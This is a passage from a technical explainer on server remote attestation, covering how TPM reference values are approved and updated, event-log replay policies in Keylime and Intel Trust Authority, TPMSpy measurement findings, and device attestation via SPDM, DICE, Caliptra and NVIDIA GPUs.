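A one-time advance approval turns a single report into a bundle and then lapses, while a standing approval does the same for every later report that matches no bundle. An administrator can also promote a report that NICo has already received.

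A bundle covers all available registers unless the administrator chooses a subset, such as the registers that past reports have shown to be stable. When a report fails, NICo can show the bundle that most closely matches it. If only PCR 1 differs, for example, a changed boot order is a plausible cause. But a small difference isn't necessarily harmless, because a malicious boot loader might change only PCR 4.

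A server that fails attestation doesn't receive the certificates it needs to communicate with NICo. It can still make a few calls that don't require them, including the one that starts a new attestation.

Because the profile includes the BIOS version, a BIOS update moves a server to a different profile. When the first server of a model goes from BIOS 1.7.8 to 1.8.0, NICo creates a profile with no bundles, and the server fails until somebody approves it. Later servers with the same values pass. Standing approvals for the old profile don't carry over to the new one, so administrators who use them still have to make a decision at each BIOS release.

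Trust on first use is weak because it assumes the first machine is clean. Suppose an operator has 100 servers of one model and checks only registers that should be identical on all of them. If the first server it approves has tampered firmware, the tampered values become the reference and the 99 clean servers fail, which the operator should notice. If a supplier delivered all 100 with the same tampered firmware, all of them would pass.

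#### Why approving every report enforces nothing

NVIDIA's troubleshooting advice includes a standing approval for every machine at a site, using PCRs 0, 3, 5 and 6. If a server arrives with modified firmware and PCR 0 holds a value that no bundle contains, NICo finds the site-wide approval and creates a bundle with that value, so the server passes. The same would happen with any other value, so no register value can make a server fail. NVIDIA warns that the approval doesn't enforce any specific values and calls for caution.

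The choice of registers also makes the resulting bundles weak. Of the four, only PCR 0 describes any code on the Dell server from the previous section. None covers the scout image, although NVIDIA says the purpose of measured boot in NICo is to check that image.

Deleting the rule doesn't remove the bundle containing X, so any server with the same profile and the same modified firmware would continue to pass until an administrator found the bundle and changed its state. NICo can also export a site's approved values for import at another site, which could spread the bad bundle. A standing approval is reasonable while an operator collects reports to learn which registers are stable, as long as nobody treats a pass during that time as a security result.

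### Values calculated before the boot

An operator that decides what each server should run can work out the expected measurements in advance. Google's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* (2024) describes such a system as of May 2024. Many of the company's data-centre machines contain several roots of trust, such as one that measures what the main processor starts and another for a network card. For each machine, fleet-management software keeps a model of the hardware, a record of the intended software, and a record of which root of trust should measure which software. It uses these to generate and sign a policy for that machine.

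The policy has an entry for each root of trust. The entry gives the certificate that the component's signatures must trace back to, its unique hardware identity, its expected firmware, and the expected measurement of each boot stage. It also gives the component's location in the machine, which automated repair systems use.

When a technician replaces a faulty network card, the repair updates the hardware model, and Google generates a new policy with the new card's identity. If an intruder swaps the card, the model doesn't change, so the new card fails the check even if it is the same product with identical firmware. A hash could not distinguish these two cases, but the system can because it has a record of which changes Google intended.

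Verifiers check a root of trust's own firmware through certificates rather than a self-reported version number. The manufacturer certifies a key for the chip, and that key certifies a second key specific to the chip and its current firmware image. The second key's certificate contains a hash of that firmware, so a chip running an older version presents a different certificate.

Google stores each signed policy on the machine it describes. The job scheduler can then check a machine just before assigning work without querying a database, so a database outage can't stop job scheduling. However, a compromised machine could present an old policy that matches old, vulnerable software. Each policy therefore has a unique revocation serial number, and Google revokes the old policy whenever the intended hardware or software changes. Verifiers keep a local list of revoked policies, which Google distributes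 separately and can update quickly in an emergency. A verifier that hasn't yet received the latest list would presumably still accept the old policy.

A machine that fails attestation gets no customer jobs or credentials, and the repair system tries to reinstall its software. Google says most failures come from bugs in software rollouts, so a rise in failures automatically stops the rollout and alerts engineers. With so many failures caused by bugs, an attack is harder to spot because it would look like another failed update. Automatic reinstallation might also remove evidence along with the malicious software.

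This approach suits a company that controls its own software builds, repairs and scheduling. A DGX B200 owner doesn't build the BIOS, so it would need to get the expected measurements from NVIDIA or a test machine. The signing system also becomes a target for attackers, since anyone who controls it can approve any state.

#### Predicting register values on one machine

The systemd project released a similar tool for single Linux computers, systemd-pcrlock, in 2023. It reads the event log and a set of files that describe the components allowed in the next boot, then calculates the register values they should produce. If a component has several permitted versions, the tool calculates the values for each one.

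The toy hash from the previous section, new P = (3 × P + m) mod 100, shows the calculation. Suppose the boot loader's measurement is 12, the current kernel's is 45 and a new kernel's is 50. The boot loader changes the register from 0 to 12. The current kernel then changes it to 81, while the new kernel would change it to 86.

Current kernel: (3 × 12 + 45) mod 100 = 81
New kernel: (3 × 12 + 50) mod 100 = 86

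Before the update, the administrator approves both 81 and 86, so the server can start either kernel. Once the new kernel has proved reliable, the administrator removes the old one from the permitted components and recalculates, which leaves only 86 approved.

Kernels are easy to handle because the tool can hash the file on disk before the server runs it. New firmware measurements are often available only after the new release has booted once. The systemd manual therefore recommends removing the firmware from the policy before an update. Afterwards the administrator records the new values and locks the firmware again. Any tampering during that interval would become part of the new reference, as in trust on first use.

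The tool uses its predictions to control when the TPM releases the server's own disk key. A remote verifier shouldn't adopt them as reference values, because an attacker who controlled the server could add a malicious kernel to the permitted components.

### A signing key that approves new values

Disk encryption makes updates riskier, because a mistake can lock a server out of its own data. According to ZEDEDA, if a firmware update on one of its devices changes a register to which the storage key is sealed, the TPM does not release the key. The device then has to recover the key from ZEDEDA's service, which in some configurations returns it only after a successful attestation. If nobody has updated the attestation template, the firmware update also makes attestation fail, and the device cannot get the key from either source.

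Owners can leave unstable registers out of the sealing rule, although PCR 0 must stay in. ZEDEDA gives the example of firmware that records the processor's live clock speed and voltage in PCR 1, whose value can then differ at every boot. Leaving PCR 1 out of the sealing rule doesn't remove it from the attestation template. ZEDEDA keeps the two settings separate so that a setting on the device can't weaken the remote check of that device. It recommends removing a register this unstable from both, although attestation then ignores it.

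A TPM can also seal a disk key to a public signing key instead of to fixed register values. Unmitigated Risk calls this the PolicyAuthorize pattern, after the TPM command that makes it possible.

1. The security team creates a signing key, and the operator seals the disk key under a rule that names the public half.
2. Before an update, the team works out the register values that the new software will produce and signs them.
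3. The server receives the update together with the signed values.
4. At the next boot, software on the server passes the signed values to the TPM. The TPM releases the disk key only if the signature is valid and the values match its registers.

The sealed disk key stays the same, so the next update needs only another signature. If the chosen registers have the same values on 1,000 servers, one signature covers all of them. A remote verifier can likewise accept any register values that the security team has signed. Anyone who steals the signing key can then approve any software.

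Old signatures remain a problem even if the signing key is safe. An attacker who can write to the boot partition could reinstall last year's kernel together with last year's signed values. Both are genuine, so the TPM would release the disk key to a kernel with a known flaw. Replacing the signing key would prevent this, but the operator would then have to reseal every disk key.

A TPM counter that can only go up can invalidate old approvals with less work. The team signs the values for release 7 on the condition that the counter is no higher than 7. After release 8 has started successfully, the server raises the counter to 8, and the TPM no longer accepts the approval for release 7. In systemd-pcrlock, a new policy replaces the old one in the TPM's memory, so the old policy doesn't remain valid.

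### Certificates for properties

Customers may want to know that a server's firmware includes a certain fix, or that its kernel loads only signed drivers, but they rarely care about a particular hash. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi and Christian Stüble proposed in 2004 that attestation should establish such properties instead of exact configurations. In this approach, called property-based attestation, an authority examines configurations and issues certificates, each linking one configuration to a property.

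Suppose a relying party requires fix F. The authority has certified that configurations A and B include it, so a server running either one passes. When the vendor releases configuration C, the authority examines it and issues another certificate, and the relying party doesn't have to change its policy. In some later versions of the scheme, a server can prove that a valid certificate covers its configuration without revealing which configuration it is, which would suit an operator that doesn't want to disclose its software.

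The authority now has to maintain the list of configurations. This takes little work if the property depends on one component. In the earlier example of 72 combinations, a property of the firmware needs only 3 certificates, one for each firmware version, but a property of the whole boot chain could need as many as 72. Some properties can also change while the machine stays the same. For example, a configuration may have no known vulnerabilities on Monday, but if a researcher publishes a flaw in it on Tuesday, the authority has to revoke the certificate.

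Property-based attestation has remained mostly academic, but the CoRIM draft includes a simpler, related mechanism that lets a vendor attach a claim to a measured state. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a component with a known vulnerability in version 1.0 but not in version 2.0. When the evidence shows version 1.0, the verifier adds the vulnerability to the server's record, and the relying party can base its decision on that. The server still sends its ordinary measurements, so this mechanism doesn't hide the configuration from the verifier.

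### Old versions that stay approved

The five approaches differ in how an update affects them, whom the verifier has to trust, and how long an old version remains acceptable.

| Approach | What breaks at an update | Who must be trusted | How long an old, vulnerable version stays acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor manifests | Nothing, if the new manifest arrives before the new firmware | The vendor and its signing key | Until the manifest expires, the vendor withdraws the entry, or the minimum version rises |
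| Trust on first use | Servers fail until somebody approves the new values | The administrators, and the state of the first machine | Until an administrator withdraws the old values |
| Values from the intended state | Servers fail if the policy and the rollout get out of step | The system that generates and signs the policies | Until verifiers learn that the old policy is no longer valid |
| Signing key | Nothing, if the team signs the new values before the reboot | The holder of the signing key | Indefinitely, unless a counter or a new key blocks it |
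| Property certificates | Nothing, if the authority has certified the new configuration | The certifying authority | Until the authority revokes the certificate |

The last column matters because approving a new release doesn't withdraw the old one. An intruder who can install firmware can reinstall an older, genuine release with a known flaw instead of writing their own. If the old values are still on the list, every hash matches.

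Old and new values must both be approved for a time, because a fleet can't update all at once. Suppose an operator updates 1,000 servers, 50 a day. A single list for the whole fleet must accept both releases until the work ends on day 20. A server updated on day 1 could go back to the old release for another 19 days without failing attestation, and the average across all servers is 9.5 days. If nobody removes the old values from the list, servers can go back to the old release indefinitely. With a separate policy for each machine, as at Google, a server's old values lose their approval as soon as verifiers receive the revocation.

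Setting a minimum version rules out all older releases at once. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) proposes one minimum for processor firmware and microcode, and another for GPU firmware and drivers. The framework, a draft for public comment from the non-profit MITRE Corporation and two companies, covers workloads in trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas that protect code and data from the rest of the machine. If the operator raises a minimum before the rollout is complete, healthy servers still waiting for the update go out of service. The operator can wait if the flaw is minor, but if attackers are already exploiting it, losing those servers for a few days may be better.

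### Insiders who approve bad values

In all of these approaches, someone has the authority to approve values, and that person may be dishonest or have lost control of an account. In NICo, an administrator who can create a standing approval can make the verifier accept any firmware, without tampering with a TPM or breaking a signature.

The MITRE framework addresses one case, in which a user with valid deployment credentials introduces compromised software. Spina and colleagues divide the reference values into two tiers, which together form a composite baseline. The platform vendor defines the values for the kernel, operating system and monitoring software, and the tenant defines those for its own applications. If the two tiers conflict, the vendor's values take precedence. Any mismatch with the composite baseline counts as a failure.

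Suppose a malicious administrator adds the hash of a modified kernel to the tenant's list. When a server starts that kernel, the verifier looks for the hash among the vendor's approved values and doesn't find it. The server fails attestation, even though the tenant's list contains the hash and has a valid signature.

This works only if the verifier can reliably tell which tier a value belongs to. Otherwise the administrator could label b as a vendor value. The framework therefore requires implementers to use separate signing keys, separate namespaces or an equivalent cryptographic record of where each value came from, and to document their method.

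The two tiers don't protect against an insider at the vendor or someone who steals the vendor's key. They also slow some legitimate changes, since a tenant that needs an urgent kernel patch has to wait for the vendor to approve it. And they work only if the vendor publishes values, which most server manufacturers don't do. Without published values, an operator would have to fill the vendor tier itself. To keep the protection, it could give the signing key for kernels and firmware to a different team from the one that approves applications, so that no single administrator could approve both.

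## Checking the boot log instead of the final value

A verifier that approves final register values has to recognise every legitimate combination of boot events. The event log lists each event separately, so the verifier can judge them one at a time instead. Matthew Garrett, a security developer, described this approach in 2016, when he was adding attestation to software for clusters of Linux servers. He proposed using the final register value only to confirm that the log is valid, and basing the decision on the log's entries.

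### Replaying the log

The check has four steps.

1. The verifier checks the quote's signature and random number as usual, and checks that the register values the server sent match the digest that the TPM signed.
2. The verifier replays the log. It sets up a simulated copy of each register at the register's starting value, then extends the copies with the hashes in the log, in order.
3. The verifier compares the simulated registers with the signed ones. If a register differs, at least one of its log entries is wrong, and the verifier can't trust any of them.
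4. The verifier applies a rule to each entry that belongs to a matching register.

The verifier has to check the quote first because an attacker can easily invent a log and register values that agree with each other. *Go Event Log* (2024), an open-source library for reading these logs, replays and interprets them but leaves checking the quote to the software that calls it. A developer who forgets that check learns only that the log and the register values match.

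Most registers start at zero, but PCR 0 may not. On servers with Intel Boot Guard, the processor sends the first measurement to the TPM at a privilege level called locality 3, which gives PCR 0 a different starting value. The firmware can't use locality 3, so it can't fake this measurement. In the toy hash from the earlier sections, new P = (3 × P + m) mod 100, a first measurement of 12 gives 12 if the register starts at 0, but 3 × 3 + 12 = 21 if it starts at 3.

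The verifier learns which starting value to use from the log's locality entry, an informational entry that the firmware doesn't extend into any register. A log from an Intel computer in strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events* has three informational entries, followed by 136 measured events. If an attacker changes the locality entry, the replay starts from the wrong value and fails. An attacker could change other informational entries without affecting the replay. TianoCore mentions one that identifies the manufacturer's reference manifest, so the verifier would still have to check the manifest's signature and age.

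### Two boots of one server

Suppose a server measures four events into one register that starts at zero. Real servers spread these events over several registers, but using one simplifies the arithmetic. Between the first and second boots, the operator updates the BIOS, and the network card moves ahead of the disk in the boot order.

| Event | First boot | Register | Second boot | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
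| BIOS code | 12 (version 1.7.8) | 12 | 58 (version 1.8.0) | 58 |
| Boot order | 30 (disk, network) | 66 | 40 (network, disk) | 14 |
| Secure Boot setting | 7 (on) | 5 | 7 (on) | 49 |
| Kernel | 45 | 60 | 45 | 92 |

A verifier that approved 60 after the first boot rejects the second, because 92 is a different number. With the log, the verifier replays the measurements 58, 40, 7 and 45, gets 92, and finds that this matches the signed value. It then applies four rules:

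- The BIOS measurement must be on the approved list, which contains 12 and 58. It is.
- The boot order doesn't matter.
- Secure Boot must be on. The log has the text "on", and the hash of that text is 7.
- The kernel's measurement must appear in a statement signed with the operator's key. It does.

The server passes. Somebody still had to add 58 to the approved list before the update, but nobody had to approve the new boot order or any combination of the old and new values.

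Suppose an attacker modifies the BIOS, changing its measurement to 63. If the rest of the second boot stays the same, the register goes through 63, 29 and 94 and ends at 27. An accurate log replays correctly, but 63 isn't on the approved list, so the server fails. If the attacker changes 63 to 58 in the log, the replay gives 92 but the TPM has signed 27, so the server fails at the third step instead.

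### Kinds of rule

The simplest rule checks each hash in the log against a set of approved hashes. For the earlier server model with 72 combinations, the verifier needs only 12 approved hashes, even if all the components share a register. The Dell server's 29 driver images would need 29 approved hashes, whichever order they loaded in. The hashes can come from a vendor's reference manifest. According to the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Trusted Computing Group's manifest format allows a manifest to include a complete event log.

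A verifier can check a logged string, such as a kernel command line, against a pattern. Garrett's example is a version of the GRUB boot loader that measures every command it runs. The operator wants to block commands that could modify the kernel after its measurement, but let the server start from either its main disk or a fallback disk. One pattern can allow both disks and nothing else.

Signature rules suit components that change often. The log contains a kernel's hash but not its signature, so the publisher has to sign a separate statement that contains the hash. Unlike the signed register values in the previous section, each signature covers only one component, so a BIOS update doesn't invalidate the kernel's signature. As with those register values, old releases with known flaws keep their valid signatures. *Attestation Security*, in the documentation for the open-source attestation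 system Keylime, therefore recommends that verifiers compare a boot loader's hash with those of current releases.

A minimum-version rule also covers future releases. Because firmware reports its own version number, the rule needs separate evidence that the firmware came from the vendor, such as a signature check by the processor.

A policy can also include a rule to ignore an event. This is safer than removing the whole register from the policy, because the verifier still includes the event in the replay and checks the other events in that register. But the verifier can ignore only a whole hash, not part of the data behind it. The boot loader systemd-boot, for example, hashes a block of hardware information that includes a field for what woke the machine, and it sets that field to zero before hashing. Otherwise the hash could change depending on how someone switched the server on, and a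 verifier would have to accept every variant or ignore the whole block.

The policy also has to cover events that no rule mentions and expected events that are missing from the log. If unknown events pass by default, an attacker can add a malicious driver. If the policy doesn't require a Secure Boot entry, a log without one might pass. Keylime advises checking the hash of every program the firmware launches during startup.

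Different parties can write different rules. In Garrett's design, the publisher of the operating system generates known-good hashes when it builds each release, and the owner keeps a short policy for each machine's own settings. The verifier merges the hashes with the policy, so the owner doesn't have to change the policy when the operating system is updated.

### The text beside each hash

Each entry in the firmware's log has a register number, an event type, a hash and descriptive data, but only the hash goes into the register. A successful replay therefore shows which hashes the TPM received for each register and in what order, but not that the event types and descriptions are true.

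Suppose the hash of the Secure Boot setting is 7 for "on" and 9 for "off". A server starts with Secure Boot off, so the firmware sends 9 to the TPM. Malicious software then changes the text in the log from "off" to "on" but leaves the 9 unchanged. The replay succeeds, and a verifier that reads only the text accepts the server. To catch this, the verifier has to hash the text itself. It gets 7, which doesn't match the 9 in the entry, so it rejects the text. Garrett's design includes this check before any pattern match.

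Checking the boot log works only if each event's hash covers its description in the log. According to the notes to *eventlog* (2024), a library for reading boot logs, event data must match the hash only "for certain kinds of events". Readers can identify these kinds in systemd's boot software from the project's documentation.

| Event | Description in the log | What the hash covers | Can the verifier check the description? |
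|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel command line | The command line | The same text | Yes |
| Boot loader settings | The file name, loader.conf | The contents of the file | No |
| Name of a section in a unified kernel image | The name | The same name in another text encoding | Yes, after converting it |
| Contents of that section | The name again | The contents | No |

When the hash covers a file's contents, the verifier has to look up the hash in a list and ignore the file name. The unified kernel image is a partial exception. Its log entries alternate between names and contents, so the verifier can check a name and use it to identify the hash that follows.

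The firmware or boot loader can write an entry whose description is false but still matches its hash. According to Keylime, any program on the server can also add entries at the end of the log, and these will replay correctly. The verifier has to check for such entries, which are out of place in a boot log because they come after the entry that marks the end of startup.

### Keylime's measured-boot policy

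Keylime's verifier requests the firmware's log and a quote that covers PCRs 0 to 9 and 11 to 14 from the server. It replays the log and applies a policy. Keylime's *Use Measured Boot* gives another reason not to rely on a list of register values at a large site. On machines that start over the network, PCR 1 includes the network card's address, so its value differs on every machine.

The policy consists of a reference state, which contains approved data, and a set of Python tests that compare the log with that data. Keylime's example policy requires the Secure Boot setting to equal "Yes". It also tests a kernel command line against a pattern that accepts any text containing "/grub". Keylime gives this as a quick illustration, and on its own the pattern is too loose for real use because it would accept a command line with an extra option that disabled a security feature.

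An operator can generate the reference state from one server's log, but it may be no more flexible than a list of register values. Red Hat's *Configuring Keylime for measured boot attestation* warns that a reference state generated this way is very strict, and that any kernel or system update will make the server fail attestation. To gain flexibility from the log, the operator has to edit the generated reference state, for instance to accept any of several kernel hashes instead of one.

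Keylime's default policy, accept-all, accepts any log contents, so a server with a malicious boot loader would pass as long as its log was accurate. Keylime's documentation, which is marked as incomplete, is inconsistent about whether accept-all even replays the log. An operator can find out by changing one hash in a test server's log and seeing whether attestation fails.

### Intel Trust Authority and "fragile" measurements

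Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024) calls measurements "fragile" if they might change on every boot or differ between identically configured systems. Customers of Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, can avoid depending on these measurements by writing policies about specific events in the log, which the service replays in full. For example, they can require Secure Boot to be on without fixing the value of PCR 7.

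If any register in the log fails to match during the replay, the service treats the log as untrustworthy and returns an error, so a mistake in an entry that the customer doesn't care about can still block attestation. Keylime lets a policy exclude registers from the replay. The log and the registers also have to use the same hash function. Intel notes that the firmware's author chooses the log's hash function, and that some manufacturers let only one bank of registers be active at a time.

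Intel's *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) event logs* (2024) includes a sample policy for a Microsoft Azure virtual machine that runs inside a trusted execution environment. The policy checks for a PCR 7 log entry with the type used for firmware configuration variables, the name SecureBoot and the data "AQ==". This is the number 1 in base64, although Intel describes it as hexadecimal.

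The policy also requires exact matches for two values. The first is the measurement of Azure's virtual machine environment, which shows that the virtual TPM comes from Azure. Intel warns that this measurement may change when Azure performs an update. The second is the security version number of the Intel software that isolates the virtual machine, which must equal 4. A host at version 5 would fail, although a minimum-version rule would accept it.

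Relying on the sample policy alone has a further weakness, because one matching entry anywhere in the log satisfies the Secure Boot condition. If a machine starts with Secure Boot off, malicious software could extend PCR 7 with the hash of an "on" setting and add the matching entry to the end of the log. The replay would succeed, the description would match its hash, and the entry would satisfy the condition. A safer rule requires exactly one Secure Boot setting, placed before the separator that the firmware adds to the register. Intel may remove misplaced entries before it applies the policy, but its documentation doesn't describe such a check.

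### A log that would not replay

A failed replay can result from a firmware bug. In *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* (2023), Garrett describes a machine whose log didn't reproduce PCR 7, so nobody could tell from the log whether Secure Boot was on. The log had an unexpected PCR 7 entry described as "Boot Guard Measured S-CRTM".

Boot Guard takes its measurements before the firmware runs, so it can't write log entries. The firmware later recalculates the same measurements and logs the results. Garrett suspected the firmware had made a mistake, but he couldn't get the correct value from the log.

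He found the value by recording the traffic to the TPM. On this machine, the TPM shared wires with the chip that stores the firmware, and the motherboard had a connector for reprogramming that chip. Garrett's team attached a logic analyser, which records digital signals, to the connector. They filtered out the traffic to the firmware chip and searched the rest for the TPM's extend command.

Two of the measurements had come from the processor at locality 3. The one for PCR 0 matched the log, but the one for PCR 7 did not. When Garrett put the recorded value into the log, the replay worked.

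His short-term solution was to build the correction into the verifier. This is safe because the corrected log must still reproduce a value that the TPM has signed. But he found no public documentation that would let him calculate the correction, so a different Boot Guard configuration might require another recording.

### Comparing logs with TPM traffic at scale

Attaching an instrument to each machine isn't practical for a fleet. Lacko and Švenda built TPMSpy to make the same comparison automatically. They rejected methods that run inside the operating system, because these miss everything before the kernel starts and depend on the system being clean. Hardware probes capture more, but they need physical access and can't easily reach a TPM built into a processor. In a virtual machine, all traffic to the TPM passes through software on the host, where another program can record it.

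TPMSpy uses QEMU, an open-source program for running virtual machines, and swtpm, which imitates a TPM in software. QEMU first opens a control channel to the TPM program and uses it to set up a second channel for commands. Lacko and Švenda therefore wrote a helper that QEMU starts in place of swtpm. The helper starts the real swtpm and TPMSpy, and connects QEMU to TPMSpy, which records each message and passes it on. They didn't have to modify QEMU, swtpm or the system under test. Other scripts log in to the virtual machine, fetch its event log, compare it with the recorded traffic and flag any differences.

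They tested systemd, which starts the services on most major Linux distributions. Since version 248, released in 2021, its documentation has listed which registers its components use, so they could compare the documentation with the recorded behaviour. They tested versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025, and booted each one 1,000 times on NixOS, a distribution that can rebuild old software versions exactly. They also recorded boots of Ubuntu 24 and Fedora 41 to 43, which include measuring services that NixOS lacks, and of Windows 11.

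In the basic set-up, the firmware's log matched the traffic. Lacko and Švenda also reported no unexpected differences in the order or values of the measurements across the 1,000 boots. This is some evidence against random reordering, but a virtual machine has the same simulated devices at every boot. The order could still vary on a physical server, whose cards take varying times to respond.

The recordings showed that version 245 of systemd-boot extended PCR 8 with the kernel command line, which the documentation did not mention until version 248. The developers had added the code in February 2016 and released it in version 230 without announcing it. For about five years, anyone attesting a server that booted with systemd-boot would have had to work out where the value in PCR 8 came from.

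systemd 251 moved the kernel command line measurement from PCR 8 to PCR 12, because GRUB also uses PCR 8. The change was documented but could still break a policy. A server with the same command line before and after the update would have new values in both registers. A rule that checked the command line in PCR 8 would have no entry to match, and unless the policy required that entry, the server could pass without any check of its command line.

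The register values also depend on the kernel version, so an operator can't predict them from the systemd version alone. Linux has measured the initial disk image into PCR 9 since version 5.17, so the team expected this measurement from systemd 251 onwards. But NixOS still used kernel 5.15 then, and the measurement appeared only with systemd 253.

### Measurements outside the firmware's log

In a second experiment, Lacko and Švenda set up systems with a unified kernel image and an encrypted root volume (the disk that holds the operating system). On Fedora 43 with systemd 258, TPMSpy recorded several measurements that the firmware's log did not contain, and some measurements that the team expected were missing.

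| Register | Measurement | Recorded by TPMSpy | In the firmware's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR 10 | Files, from Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) | Yes | No |
| PCR 11 | Kernel and initial disk image | Yes | Yes |
| PCR 11 | Later phases of the boot | Yes | No |
| PCR 12 | Kernel command line | No | No |
| PCR 15 | Machine's identifier | Yes | No |
| PCR 15 | Identity of the file systems | No | No |
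| PCR 15 | Value derived from the disk's encryption key | Only after the team enabled it with a kernel option | No |

The missing command line in PCR 12 probably isn't a gap. According to systemd's documentation, systemd-boot doesn't separately measure a command line built into a unified kernel image. The missing encryption key matters more, because with the default settings in this test, PCR 15 wouldn't show that somebody had swapped the encrypted disk for another, though an operator might expect it to.

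Programs that run after the firmware has handed over control make the later measurements and keep their own logs. IMA uses a separate file because it can produce hundreds of measurements, which might not fit in the memory reserved for the firmware's log. Since version 255, systemd has written its measurements to another file. Earlier versions recorded them only in the system journal.

Lacko and Švenda conclude that these inconsistencies prevent reliable remote attestation and disk decryption on such systems. Their experiments support the narrower claim that the firmware's log alone can't account for PCRs 10, 11 and 15. A verifier that replays only that log will find a mismatch on a healthy server. In the toy hash, suppose replaying the firmware's log gives 40 for PCR 11, and two later boot phases have measurements 5 and 9.

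After the first phase: (3 × 40 + 5) mod 100 = 25
After the second phase: (3 × 25 + 9) mod 100 = 84

The verifier calculates 40, the TPM signs 84, and nothing in the firmware's log accounts for the difference.

The verifier can solve this by asking for all the logs. For PCR 11, it replays the firmware's entries first and then systemd's, since systemd's services start later. IMA keeps adding entries while the server runs, so its log may include entries added after the TPM produced the quote. The IMA documentation advises replaying entries until the result matches the quote and discarding the rest. If two programs extended the same register at the same time and kept separate logs, the verifier wouldn't know what order to replay the entries in. A talk at the Linux conference All Systems Go! proposed a single log for the whole system.

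For the boot phases, the verifier may not need a second log. According to systemd's documentation, the services always measure the strings "enter-initrd", "leave-initrd", "sysinit" and "ready", in that order. A verifier can hash these strings itself, extend its simulated PCR 11 with them, and compare the result with the quote. This fails if the quote arrives before the boot has finished or if an administrator has defined extra phases. It also doesn't work for PCR 15, where the values are specific to each machine.

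Keylime handles this by letting a policy leave PCR 11 out of the replay. This stops the false alarms, but nothing then confirms the log's entries for that register, so an attacker could rewrite them freely. On a server that starts from a unified kernel image, these include the entries for the kernel, the initial disk image and the command line. Rules about those components would have to use PCR 4, where the firmware measures the whole image as one program.

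Before a rollout, an operator could use TPMSpy to find such problems by starting a new operating-system image in a virtual machine and noting which registers it extends and where it logs the extensions. The results for PCRs 0 to 7 wouldn't apply to a physical server, which has different firmware. TPMSpy also can't detect a component that nobody measured, because it produces no TPM traffic or log entry.

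## Graphics processors, network cards and management controllers

Most of the example server's firmware runs on the GPUs, switch chips, network cards and BMC. These parts normally send no measurements to the motherboard's TPM, so the TPM's quote contains little information about them.

PCR 2 comes closest to covering device firmware, because it includes driver images stored on the cards. But the main processor runs those images, and a network card's internal firmware is a separate program. An attacker who modified only that firmware would leave PCR 2 at its usual value. Legitimate changes can also go unnoticed, since no PCR has to change when the example server's BMC moves from firmware 26.03.03 to 26.06.24.

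UEFI firmware can in principle request measurements from a device during startup and add them to the TPM, but only if both the firmware and the device support it. Otherwise the verifier has to get evidence from each device.

### Signed measurements from a device

The usual way to request that evidence is the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), published by DMTF, an industry group that writes standards for managing computers. The requester sends requests, and the device responds to them.

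1. The two sides agree on a version of the protocol and on which cryptographic algorithms to use.
2. The device sends its certificates. The requester follows them up to a manufacturer's root certificate that it already holds.
3. The requester sends a new random number and asks for the device's measurements.
4. The device returns numbered measurements and a signature that covers both the measurements and the random number.

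Each measurement has an index, a type, a size and a value. The type shows whether the value is a hash or raw data, such as a version number, and whether it describes code or settings.

Unlike a PCR, an SPDM report keeps its measurements separate, so their order doesn't matter and a mismatch points to one index. As with rules over a boot log, the verifier needs reference values for each part but not for each combination of parts. The drawback is that the verifier also accepts combinations the vendor never tested.

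SPDM defines the messages but not how a device measures itself. If the firmware being measured also calculated the hashes and could use the signing key without restriction, a malicious version could sign the genuine version's hashes. So the device needs something beneath the firmware that the firmware can't change.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a Trusted Computing Group design that makes a device's key depend on the hash of its firmware. The manufacturer puts a different secret in each device. At startup, fixed code or circuitry hashes the first piece of firmware, combines that hash with the device secret, and blocks access to the secret until the next reset.

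firmware secret = H(device secret ‖ firmware hash)

The firmware receives only the result and uses it to derive its keys. The toy hash from the earlier sections, new P = (3 × P + m) mod 100, shows the effect if P is the device secret and m is the firmware's hash.

| Device secret | Firmware hash | Firmware secret |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 (old release) | (3 × 20 + 12) mod 100 = 72 |
| 20 | 58 (new release) | (3 × 20 + 58) mod 100 = 18 |
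| 20 | 63 (tampered) | (3 × 20 + 63) mod 100 = 23 |
| 31 (another device) | 12 (old release) | (3 × 31 + 12) mod 100 = 5 |

The tampered firmware gets 23. With a real hash function, it couldn't work out 72 or 18, so it couldn't sign with either genuine release's key. Multi-stage firmware can repeat the calculation at each stage, using the previous stage's secret as an input, so a change in an early stage changes every later key.

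An update therefore changes the key even on a healthy device. As with the roots of trust in Google's machines, a longer-lived key certifies each new key together with the firmware's hash. A verifier that checks these certificates accepts the new key once it has approved the new hash. If the operator instead relied on a public key saved when the server arrived, attestation would fail after every update. Data encrypted under the old firmware secret also becomes unreadable unless the device first re-encrypts it under the new secret.

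Reinstalling the old release restores 72 and the old key because the inputs are the same. The certificate for that key is still genuine, so the verifier has to compare the firmware hash with a current list, as Google's per-machine policies do.

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that chip designers can build into processors, GPUs and other data-centre chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced it in 2022. It boots from its own read-only memory, holds the device secret, derives keys as in DICE, and signs measurements of the chip's firmware. Its design is public, unlike those of most vendors' security processors, and a verifier can expect similar evidence from different companies' chips that use it. But a customer can't easily confirm that a finished chip contains the published design. Caliptra also depends on other parts of the chip for some of its measurements, much as a TPM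 does.

### NVIDIA's report on a GPU

NVIDIA's GPU attestation combines signed SPDM measurements with a key that depends on firmware. Gu, Valdez and colleagues give the most detailed outside account in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026). They studied the H100, the generation before the example server's B200, by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents and open-source code. They focused on confidential-computing mode, which extends a trusted execution environment from the main processor to the GPU. In its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, NVIDIA advises checking that this mode is on when a report can't be retrieved, so an owner who runs the server without it may not be able to get the evidence.

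NVIDIA burns an identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. The GPU derives an attestation key from a fused secret and certain firmware measurements, and uses it to sign reports. The identity key signs the attestation key's certificate. A complete chain has five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The verifier replaces the driver's root certificate with its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also checks NVIDIA's online service for revoked certificates.

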